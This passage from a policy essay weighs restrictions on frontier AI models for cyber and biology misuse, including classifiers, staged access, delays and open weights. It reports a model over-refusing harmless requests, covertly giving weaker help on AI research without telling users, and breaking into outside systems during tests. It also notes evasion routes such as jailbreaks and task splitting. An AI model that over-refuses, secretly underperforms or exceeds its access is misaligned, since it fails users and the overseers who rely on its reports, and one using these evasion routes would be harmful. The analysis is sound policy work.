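The two middle classes are harder to tell apart because the same request can belong to either. For example, a bank engineer's request to search for flaws moves from the high-risk class to the low-risk one once rival models can find the same flaws.

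Context also separates honest from criminal requests within the high-risk class. A security firm testing a bank's network under contract will guess passwords and move from one computer to the next, as a thief would. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. But a thief can also claim to have a contract, and a classifier that sees only the conversation can't tell whether the claim is true. For now, Fable 5 is supposed to block both kinds of request.

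A classifier can tell apart some uses of a model's coding skill, even though the skill itself probably can't be divided cleanly into attack and defence. The commentator thezvi raised that difficulty as an objection in *AI #173*, written during the forced withdrawal of Fable 5, and argued that a model either is or isn't highly skilled at writing secure code. Anthropic lets Fable 5 find many flaws but blocks it from automatically writing the code that exploits them. An attacker can sometimes write that code himself from a report of the flaw, so the block makes his work harder but doesn't stop him altogether.

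Refusals and classifiers work best against people with little skill or patience. They may also help a developer notice and suspend an account that keeps making the same forbidden request. They work less well against people who know how to find a jailbreak, as the GAO's investigators did, or who can divide a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless. Classifiers offer no protection against someone who has the model's weights, since he can run the model without the classifiers.

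### Staged access and the defenders' head start

If a conversation can't show who is asking, the developer can use staged access and check before the conversation begins.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The company instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before less careful people had a model with similar abilities.

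OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. It slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The public version, released in September, refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams were to receive a version without cyber guardrails. Paying customers would get the model after Google had strengthened its safeguards. Fairwind initially admitted government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software, according to Business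 Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*. Those organizations must limit the tools to their internal security teams and use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

The argument for staged access is that a software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it. If defenders have the better model first, they can find and repair the flaw, and distribute the repair, before attackers have a tool that would find it. A repair to common software goes to everyone who uses that software, so one company with access to the model can protect many others, such as a bank that has no part in Project Glasswing.

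This only works if people make the repairs. Google says Argon found a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed in software hospitals use worldwide, but Help Net Security notes that Google did not say whether anyone had patched it. Finding a thousand flaws doesn't help much if engineers can repair only fifty a month. Anthropic points out that repairs can also help attackers, who can sometimes study a repair to work out how to exploit the flaw. A hospital that installs updates slowly may therefore be in more danger after the repair comes out than before.

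The argument is much weaker in biology, where there is nothing like a software patch to distribute. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Google does give selected biology researchers and governments more access to its models, and classes this as a "low-risk" restricted release. Having fewer users still reduces the chance that one of them is dangerous.

Staged access stops most strangers, including skilled ones, because a criminal who is good at jailbreaks still can't use a model without an account. It fails when a trusted organization loses control of a password or employs someone who would misuse the model. Google says more than 650 partners take part in Fairwind. If each independently had a one in a thousand chance of letting a criminal in during a year, the chance of at least one such lapse would be about 48%. But a lapse like this is less serious than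 losing the weights, because the developer can still monitor the account and shut it off.

Vetting also requires someone to decide whom to trust. When Google offered an earlier security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and partners in July 2026, it had published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. A developer that chooses mainly its own large customers may leave out a small software maker whose code runs in many hospitals.

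### Delay

A developer can also delay a model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November 2026 to January. Johnson instead describes this six-week delay as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the decision.

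In a separate step that bears more directly on misuse, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause did not stop every launch. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

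Delaying training stops everyone for a while, the bank's engineer as well as the thief, because nobody can use or steal a model that doesn't exist. When the delay ends, both are back where they were unless the developer has used the time well. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic said it would use the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work and to improve the protection of its weights. If that work succeeds, later restrictions on the model will be more effective.

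Other developers can undo the benefit of delaying a release. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is two months behind and keeps working, the delay cuts the developer's lead to about two weeks. The rival may then release a similar model with weaker safeguards, and attackers will use that one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a broader form of this objection. He thinks that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He is mainly concerned with controlling AI systems much more capable than people, a problem that may take far longer to solve than improving a misuse classifier. But the same limit applies to misuse, because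 one company's delay can't keep an ability from attackers for longer than its lead lasts.

A critic at Tech Trenches also objects, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, that the only evidence for either the original training date or the new one comes from Anthropic's own documents. The critic accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic mentioned one in the filing for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

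### Unpublished weights and weaker open models

The simplest restriction for a developer that normally publishes its weights is to keep them private. Alibaba did this in autumn 2026 with the newest version of Qwen, its flagship model. According to Ding and Anderson, previous versions were among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world. Anyone who has a copy can keep it, so the decision restricts access only to the abilities that the new version adds.

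Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who thinks that leaving material on cyberattacks out of training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness. He also says that no current method can eliminate a model's risk.

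Some attackers clearly want open models. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Leaving a dangerous skill out of an open model might stop attackers who use the model as downloaded. It is less likely to stop a group that can train the skill back in, particularly if the model is still excellent at programming.

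Before Z.AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it gave defenders a head start by carrying out security reviews and warning organizations about flaws in their systems. This might be a useful pattern for other open developers, because it protects people against flaws the model can find when it is released. It doesn't cover flaws that someone finds with the model a year later, after adding better tools or training it further.

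### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a closed model stops being useful against an attacker once he can get a comparable model elsewhere. Estimates of how long this takes vary. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months, while Maiwald and colleagues put the gap at "a few months" in October 2026. Amodei said in November that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, but his comparison is different because some Chinese models, including the newest Qwen, are closed.

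These estimates are also general, and the lag for a particular dangerous ability may be quite different. If Chinese developers keep reducing the cyber abilities of their open models, attackers may wait longer for a good free hacking tool than for a good free translator. But attackers would no longer have to wait if even one developer published a strong model without such reductions.

An invented example shows how a lag of four to seven months could help defenders. Suppose a closed model, available only to vetted defenders, finds a serious flaw in software that runs on 10,000 bank servers. The software's maker needs two months to confirm the flaw and prepare a patch. The banks then install it on half of the remaining unpatched servers each month.

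| When attackers get a comparable model | Time for installing repairs | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| At once, with no restriction | None | 10,000 |
| After four months | Two months | 2,500 |
| After seven months | Five months | About 310 |

In this example, a four-month lag protects three-quarters of the servers, and three more months protect most of the rest. But if the developer spent the first six weeks deciding whom to trust, a four-month lag would leave only two weeks to install repairs, and about 7,100 servers would still be vulnerable when attackers got their model.

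The example is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out attackers who learn about the flaw by studying the repair, and it assumes that the banks install repairs steadily, whereas some old machines may never get one. It also covers only one flaw. By the time the open-weight model arrives, the closed developer may have a better model that finds new flaws, so defenders may need a new head start with each generation of models.

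Seven months would achieve much less against a biological threat, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine normally takes far longer. A short restriction might still give DNA suppliers time to improve how they screen orders. Anyone who defends a temporary restriction should be able to name a task like this and explain why people could finish it before the restriction stops working.

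### Models kept inside the company

A developer that never releases a dangerous model doesn't avoid all these difficulties, because people inside the company may still use it a great deal. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which its staff were using "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios. An employee could misuse such a model, or the model could do harm without anyone intending it.

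Something like the second of these happened repeatedly in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into other organizations' systems, several of them during security tests. In one of Google's cases, the model guessed passwords. Restricting which customers may use a model would not have prevented these break-ins, because no customer was involved. Developers need other measures against them, such as disconnecting test systems from the internet and monitoring what the model does on them.

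Someone could also steal the weights. A thief would have the model without its classifiers and could try to train away its refusals, so theft would defeat every restriction that depends on the developer's control. Only removing the knowledge from the model would still offer some protection. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make theft harder. Mathur reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei said was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Many of these issues may have been minor, but one serious flaw might be enough for a thief to get in.

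An amateur has almost no chance of stealing a leading model and running it, but an intelligence service has a much better one. A government that mainly fears such a service should therefore check how well the developer protects its weights before asking it to withdraw a model from the public. If the protection is poor, the service could still steal the model after the bank's engineer had lost access to it.

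## General usefulness and what restriction takes away

When a restriction works, the bank's engineer loses the same help as the thief. The fifth premise of the case for restriction is that such losses are smaller than the harm the restriction prevents. The size of these losses depends largely on whether a developer can remove a model's dangerous knowledge and keep the useful knowledge.

### How far dangerous and useful knowledge come apart

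A model's dangerous knowledge might be a small body of facts, such as facts about poisons, which a developer could remove with little loss to most users. Or it might be an ability that comes with general skill in code, biology or mathematics, much as anyone who understands locks can work out how to pick one. Removing that ability would also make the model worse for legitimate uses.

Models with more general skill seem to score higher on specialised tests. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, among models without chat training, general ability and scores on the WMDP questions had a correlation of between 0.88 and 0.93 in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise in step. Those models are very old, but newer ones follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes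 76 problems in analysing biological data, each of which at least one human expert had solved. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved 36.8%, and Mythos Preview solved 82.6%.

However, a correlation can't show that the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable. A longer encyclopaedia has more pages on both butterflies and poisons, but an editor can still cut the pages on poisons. The better test is to remove one kind of knowledge and check what else the model loses.

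In biology, removal works fairly well for facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost the targeted biology without getting noticeably worse at unrelated subjects. Li and colleagues removed knowledge after training, and their models' scores on the 122 unpublished questions fell along with their scores on the public ones, so the most hazardous facts were lost along with the less hazardous ones near them. This suggests that dangerous facts can be separated from other knowledge, but not cleanly, and a virologist might need some of what the method removed.

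A model built for another purpose can still learn dangerous facts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for programming scored 78.1% on the WMDP biology questions. Three comparable open models scored between 83% and 87%.

Skill in biological research is harder to remove than facts. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use in gene therapy. It had not explicitly trained them for this, but its Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models by reasoning alone. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and the model might keep that skill even if a filter removed every text on dangerous viruses.

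In cybersecurity, nearly all of the danger is skill of this kind, because a model that repairs programs has to understand how they fail. Early evidence was less clear. *Safetywashing* found a much weaker link between general ability and scores on a test of exploiting flaws, and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) found that the model knew more security theory than an earlier one but was no better at practical hacking exercises. Those models may have been too weak to hack much, however good they were at other things. Mythos Preview's hacking skill, which Anthropic attributes to general gains, suggests that hacking has since caught up with other abilities.

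A developer can remove some dangerous biology knowledge with a modest loss of usefulness, mostly to specialists, but can remove very little hacking skill without making the model a worse programmer.

The position partly reverses when a developer leaves the knowledge in the model and restricts its use. In cybersecurity, a classifier can allow the search for flaws and block the writing of attacks, as Fable 5.1 has done since September 2026. In biology, legitimate and harmful projects may require the same step. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A rule against helping with either step would also block medical research that depends on it.

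### The safety margin as a choice between errors

A wider safety margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The classifier is accurate, but harmful requests are so rare that about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

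The developer could also choose a looser or stricter setting. These figures are invented too.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Middle: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Strict: catches 100%, wrongly blocks 5% | 100 | About 50,000 |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. Moving to the strict setting stops one more harmful request and blocks another 40,000 harmless ones. The strict setting might be justified if that one request could lead to an epidemic, but far too restrictive if it could lead to a stolen password.

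Anthropic chose something close to the strict setting for biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It says it knew this would frustrate honest users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. It also says the alternative was to keep the whole model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better classifier. If so, blocking biology queries spared users such as programmers and accountants a delay, but left biologists unable to use the model for most work in their field.

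A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer harmful ones. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it, and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous and dual-use research, but didn't publish the rate at which it misses harmful requests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from a smaller safety margin.

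### What the safeguards cost Fable's users

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But if the safeguards triggered in exactly 5% of a million sessions, and 100 of the million were harmful, at least 49,900 of the 50,000 interrupted sessions would be harmless.

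Most later figures are comparisons with earlier versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than with Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these figures can be multiplied, cybersecurity blocks have fallen to roughly 16% of their level at launch, and biology blocks to roughly 9%. Cybersecurity blocks fell partly because Anthropic now permits searches for flaws that it used to block.

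Users' complaints show what these mistakes were like. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it touched on cybersecurity, according to SC Media. The security veteran Matt Suiche found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports a complaint by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in software security. These cases show that some of the mistakes had nothing to do with dangerous work, but they can't show how common the mistakes were, because people who have no trouble rarely post about it.

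Blocks also affected people doing authorized work that really was dual use. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told Information Age (*Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*) that Fable 5 handed every turn of an authorized break-in test over to Opus 4.8. He meant this partly as praise, because the safeguard had held up under sustained pressure. But it also means that a security firm hired to test a bank can't use the best public model for the job.

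A rerouted request still gets an answer, so the user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference can be large in cybersecurity. Opus 4.8's system card, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes the model as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". The loss is smaller across ordinary work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, scored 55.8% and 60.9% on one programming test. On a test of scientific computing reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

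Restriction also causes smaller annoyances. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers also check files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has answered, so a biologist may pay for a request that was blocked by mistake.

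### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also had a restriction that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to the model's 319-page system card, Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Users weren't notified when this happened, although they did see a notice when another model took over a cybersecurity or biology request. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

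AI researchers objected within hours. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and block fewer honest requests. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic told The Register that the restriction was meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to speed up rival models.

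The argument for narrowness has some force, but the 0.03% figure greatly understates the harm of hiding the restriction. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model is weak or the safeguard has intervened. She doesn't know to ask another model, and may abandon a good idea because Fable 5 made it look unpromising. If the block were visible, she would lose only that answer and would know it had been blocked. Hiding the restriction also means that everyone who works near the restricted subject has to doubt every disappointing answer, including the great majority that the safeguard didn't affect.

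Goldman also quotes critics who objected to more than the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Making the limits visible doesn't resolve his complaint, because Fable 5 and 5.1 still send a narrow set of AI development tasks to a weaker model.

### What defenders gained under Project Glasswing

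Members of Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview when almost nobody else did, so their results give some idea of what other defenders were missing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, while earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in another, according to Stokel-Walker. A partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

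Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and use the code in such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. These were the results by late May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Experts checked, from those rated high or critical | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed as real | 1,587 |
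| Experts confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the model's findings that experts checked were real flaws. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design repairs.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. He was right about the patches at the time, although Anthropic had already said that many reports were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs. Withholding details of a flaw until people have fixed it is reasonable, but it makes the totals hard to check.

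His claim about other models seems too strong given Mozilla's results, though Mozilla's team may also have searched harder the second time. If he is right, defenders would lose little without Mythos, but restricting it would also prevent little harm, because attackers could use other models too.

Public models already provide some of the benefit. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks this went faster mainly because companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Withholding Mythos therefore denies such a company only the chance to fix flaws that Mythos would have found and Opus 4.7 missed. These may include the subtlest and most dangerous flaws, but there are fewer of them than in the headline totals.

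### Who goes without

In June 2026, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 200. Chris Boehm, of the security company Zero Networks, argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a tool available to only 200 organizations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Anthropic largely conceded the point, estimating in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the project would have reached one in a thousand.

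The company chose partners whose software many people rely on. For most of these partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, since people outside the project also get the fixes to widely used software. But nobody in the project will scan the appointment system that a local programmer wrote for a small clinic.

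Foreign organizations may wait even longer. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, but Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organizations. Stokel-Walker warns that such limits could push companies abroad towards weaker tools, Chinese systems or workarounds that are harder to monitor. Peter Swire adds that the United States harms its own security if its allies can't protect their critical infrastructure. Nationality is therefore a poor measure of who is dangerous, though governments may find it much easier to check than intentions.

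Biologists lost more than most users. In August, Anthropic still described Fable 5 as unusable for professional biology research and drug development. When it later offered scientists discounted plans, it said those in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus models. The company's own protein designers reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of their work about ten times faster. Even if that figure is too high, scientists outside the company could not get the same help.

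### How much trusted access can give back

Much of this loss could be temporary. With staged access, a developer can lift only the safeguards that obstruct a vetted user's work. Anthropic does this through a Cyber Verification Program for security workers and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. In November 2026, both were taking applications for Mythos 5.2.

Help Net Security reports that business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining either programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This gives defenders the help they most need from the model without unrestricted access to it. Mozilla, which has direct access, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of its earlier scans with Mythos 5.1.

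Access for biologists came more slowly. Anthropic announced its plans in June, enrolled the first participants by about the start of September, and did not say how many there were. The potential benefit is considerable. In tests that two outside organizations checked in the laboratory, nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. But attaching to a target is only the first step in developing many drugs. These were also Anthropic's own tests, so they are little evidence of what participants have achieved.

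Biologists might not need the strongest model to get most of this benefit. On a later test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. The verification programme also relaxes the safeguards on Opus, so it could be worthwhile for scientists even if Anthropic withheld Mythos.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In April it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and in May it began sponsoring vetted developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness. Hindustan Times reports that about 2,000 AI agents using the model analysed data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes to look for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases. This saved a great deal of time, but scientists still have to find out whether the clues are useful. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and commitments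 of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, may extend such work.

Trusted-access schemes favour people whom an institution can vouch for. A hospital's security team can fairly easily prove what it does, while a student or a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not be able to. To show how much of the lost benefit these schemes have restored, developers would need to publish how many people applied, how many they accepted, and how long applicants waited.

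## Weighing expected harm against lost benefit

A restriction may be right even if defenders and biologists lose a lot, as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the lost benefit, as the fifth premise requires. Users lose that benefit every day, while the harm is a disaster that will probably never happen, so comparing the two takes some arithmetic and a lot of judgement.

### A rule for the comparison

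The usual way to compare a certain cost with a possible loss is to multiply the loss by its chance. For a model, this gives a simple rule. Restrict it if:

added yearly chance of disaster × loss × share of the added risk removed > yearly benefit lost

The chance of harm that a model adds depends on its uplift and on how many people would try to use it for harm. The share of that added chance that a restriction removes depends on which of those people it stops.

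Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and that restricting the model would cost its users $200 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to about 75,000 deaths. If the model adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of disaster, a restriction that removes all the added risk breaks even, because $1 trillion divided by 5,000 is $200 million. If the restriction removes only half the added risk, it breaks even when the model adds 1 in 2,500.

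| Added yearly chance of disaster | Net yearly gain if fully effective | Net yearly gain if half effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $1.8 billion | $800 million |
| 1 in 2,500 | $200 million | Zero |
| 1 in 5,000 | Zero | −$100 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | −$180 million | −$190 million |

A measure can pass this test and still be worse than an alternative. If the added chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is $500 million a year. Withdrawing the model prevents all of it at a cost of $200 million, for a net gain of $300 million. A classifier that prevented 80% of the loss and cost users only $20 million would have a net gain of $380 million. Withdrawing the model instead would prevent another $100 million of expected loss but cost another $180 million, so the developer should choose the classifier.

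The lost benefit is also hard to add up. Withdrawing a model leaves defenders with more unfixed flaws and may discourage people from building later models. Tyler Cowen made a broad version of this second point in The Free Press, writing that the June 2026 order was the kind of move that could cripple AI progress in the United States and elsewhere.

### The number nobody can measure

No trial can measure a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster per year. Ruling out a chance that high with 95% confidence would require observing a country for about 15,000 years without a disaster, and developers replace their models within months.

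Researchers can try to break the yearly chance of a disaster into parts. Suppose two groups a year make a serious attempt, and the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Together they add about 1 in 5,000 a year. But even the increase per attempt is far too small to measure in a trial. About 30,000 participants would have to use the model for a 95% chance of seeing even one extra success, and no responsible researcher would let them attempt a real disaster. The largest recent trial had 527 participants, who only wrote plans.

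Trials can show whether a model helps with one step, such as a laboratory task. Someone still has to judge how much that step matters to the whole attack and how many people would attempt it. If one expert expects twenty serious attempts a year and another expects one every five years, their estimates differ by a factor of 100 even if they agree about every trial. If the chance per attempt is 1 in 10,000, the first expert would get 1 in 500 a year and favour the restriction in the table, while the second would get 1 in 50,000 a year and oppose it.

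Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes numerical estimates of AI catastrophe on similar grounds. Its two authors, who admit they have no special knowledge of AI, urge people to examine how a disaster would happen and what assumptions lie behind any "seemingly precise" figure. This is good advice, because the precision of a figure like 1 in 5,000 comes from division rather than evidence.

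The rule is still useful because people can apply it without knowing the exact chance, as long as they can judge whether it is above or below the break-even point. The rule also exposes odd combinations of beliefs. For example, someone who puts the added chance at one in a million but still wants a withdrawal that costs $200 million a year must believe the disaster would cost at least $200 trillion, well above the world's yearly output.

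### Precaution and the value of waiting

When people can't agree on how likely a disaster is, some argue for caution because a disaster may be permanent and a delay is not. Several people who build the models take this view. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* summarizes an Axios report that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether some unreleased models can be released safely. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "common limits" across the industry, which developers would pass only if they understood their models' behaviour well enough. These researchers mainly fear losing control of a model, rather than criminals learning from it, but the same argument applies to both risks.

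Weighing expected harm against lost benefit applies most clearly to open-weight models, because developers lose control of them once they publish the weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

The simple rule leaves out the value of being able to change course. In another invented example, experts think there is a 10% chance that a model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and a 90% chance that it adds nothing. The average added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $100 million a year. The model's benefit is $200 million a year, so the rule favours release. But suppose six months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and people would use it for five years.

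| Choice | Expected net benefit over five years |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $500 million |
| Test for six months, then publish the weights only if the model is safe | $810 million |
| Release a closed model now, test it, and withdraw it if it is dangerous | $860 million |

Delaying an open-weight release gives up half a year of benefit, but it avoids a 10% chance of releasing a model that does $1 billion of expected harm a year and can't be withdrawn. A closed model doesn't need the delay because the developer can withdraw it. Precaution is therefore a much stronger reason to delay an open-weight release than a closed one, as long as withdrawal works and nobody has stolen the closed model's weights in the meantime.

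Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient may die before researchers find a drug, and a hospital may lose its records to an attack that a better model would have helped prevent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warns in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that delaying American releases by even a month could cause the country to lose its lead. He adds that there are few precedents for judging biological risk. Criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, and this has rarely become a significant problem. He says he would change his approach if harmful examples began to emerge.

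Acting early also means acting on poor information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. The company worried that a law written then would impose useless duties and miss the real danger, so it supported rules requiring developers to disclose their safety tests.

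Zuckerberg's plan to respond to harmful examples works only if the first one does little harm. Someone who favours precaution can accept that delay is costly and still support it when people will use the time to learn something or prepare. In the example above, a six-month delay in which nobody tests the model costs $100 million and reveals nothing. Anyone arguing for delay therefore needs to specify what people will do during it and when it will end. Demanding proof that a model is safe can't meet that condition, because no test could provide the proof.

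### How much evidence a restriction needs

Supporters of the marginal-risk view hold that anyone who wants to restrict a model should show that it adds to the danger people already face.

Nearly 150 security leaders took this position in an open letter in June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized the letter. SC Media reports that it describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Anthropic argued much the same in its defence, and added that developers could release almost nothing new if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

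In a 2024 essay quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, Zuckerberg had suggested a different comparison, which starts by asking whether a model can do more harm than information from a quick web search. That was a reasonable baseline for a model that only answered questions. But a search engine can't break into a network, so almost any leading model would now look dangerous beside one, and the letter's comparison with other current models is more informative.

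Critics of the marginal-risk view can reply that evidence often comes too late. If nobody can measure the chance of a disaster, a government that waits for proof may not act until the disaster happens.

But people who take the marginal-risk view don't have to demand proof of a disaster. A government that has seen one model find a flaw can give the same code to five others, which takes hours and costs very little. If all five find the flaw, finding it is no longer a reason to withdraw the first model. A laboratory trial takes months, so in biology officials may have to act on weaker evidence. They can use the decision rule to estimate how much weaker it can be. If a narrow classifier costs users $20 million a year instead of $200 million, the break-even chance falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. It makes sense to require strong evidence for withdrawing a closed model and much less for blocking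 a few topics or briefly delaying an open-weight release, which nobody can undo.

### Whether openness helps defenders more

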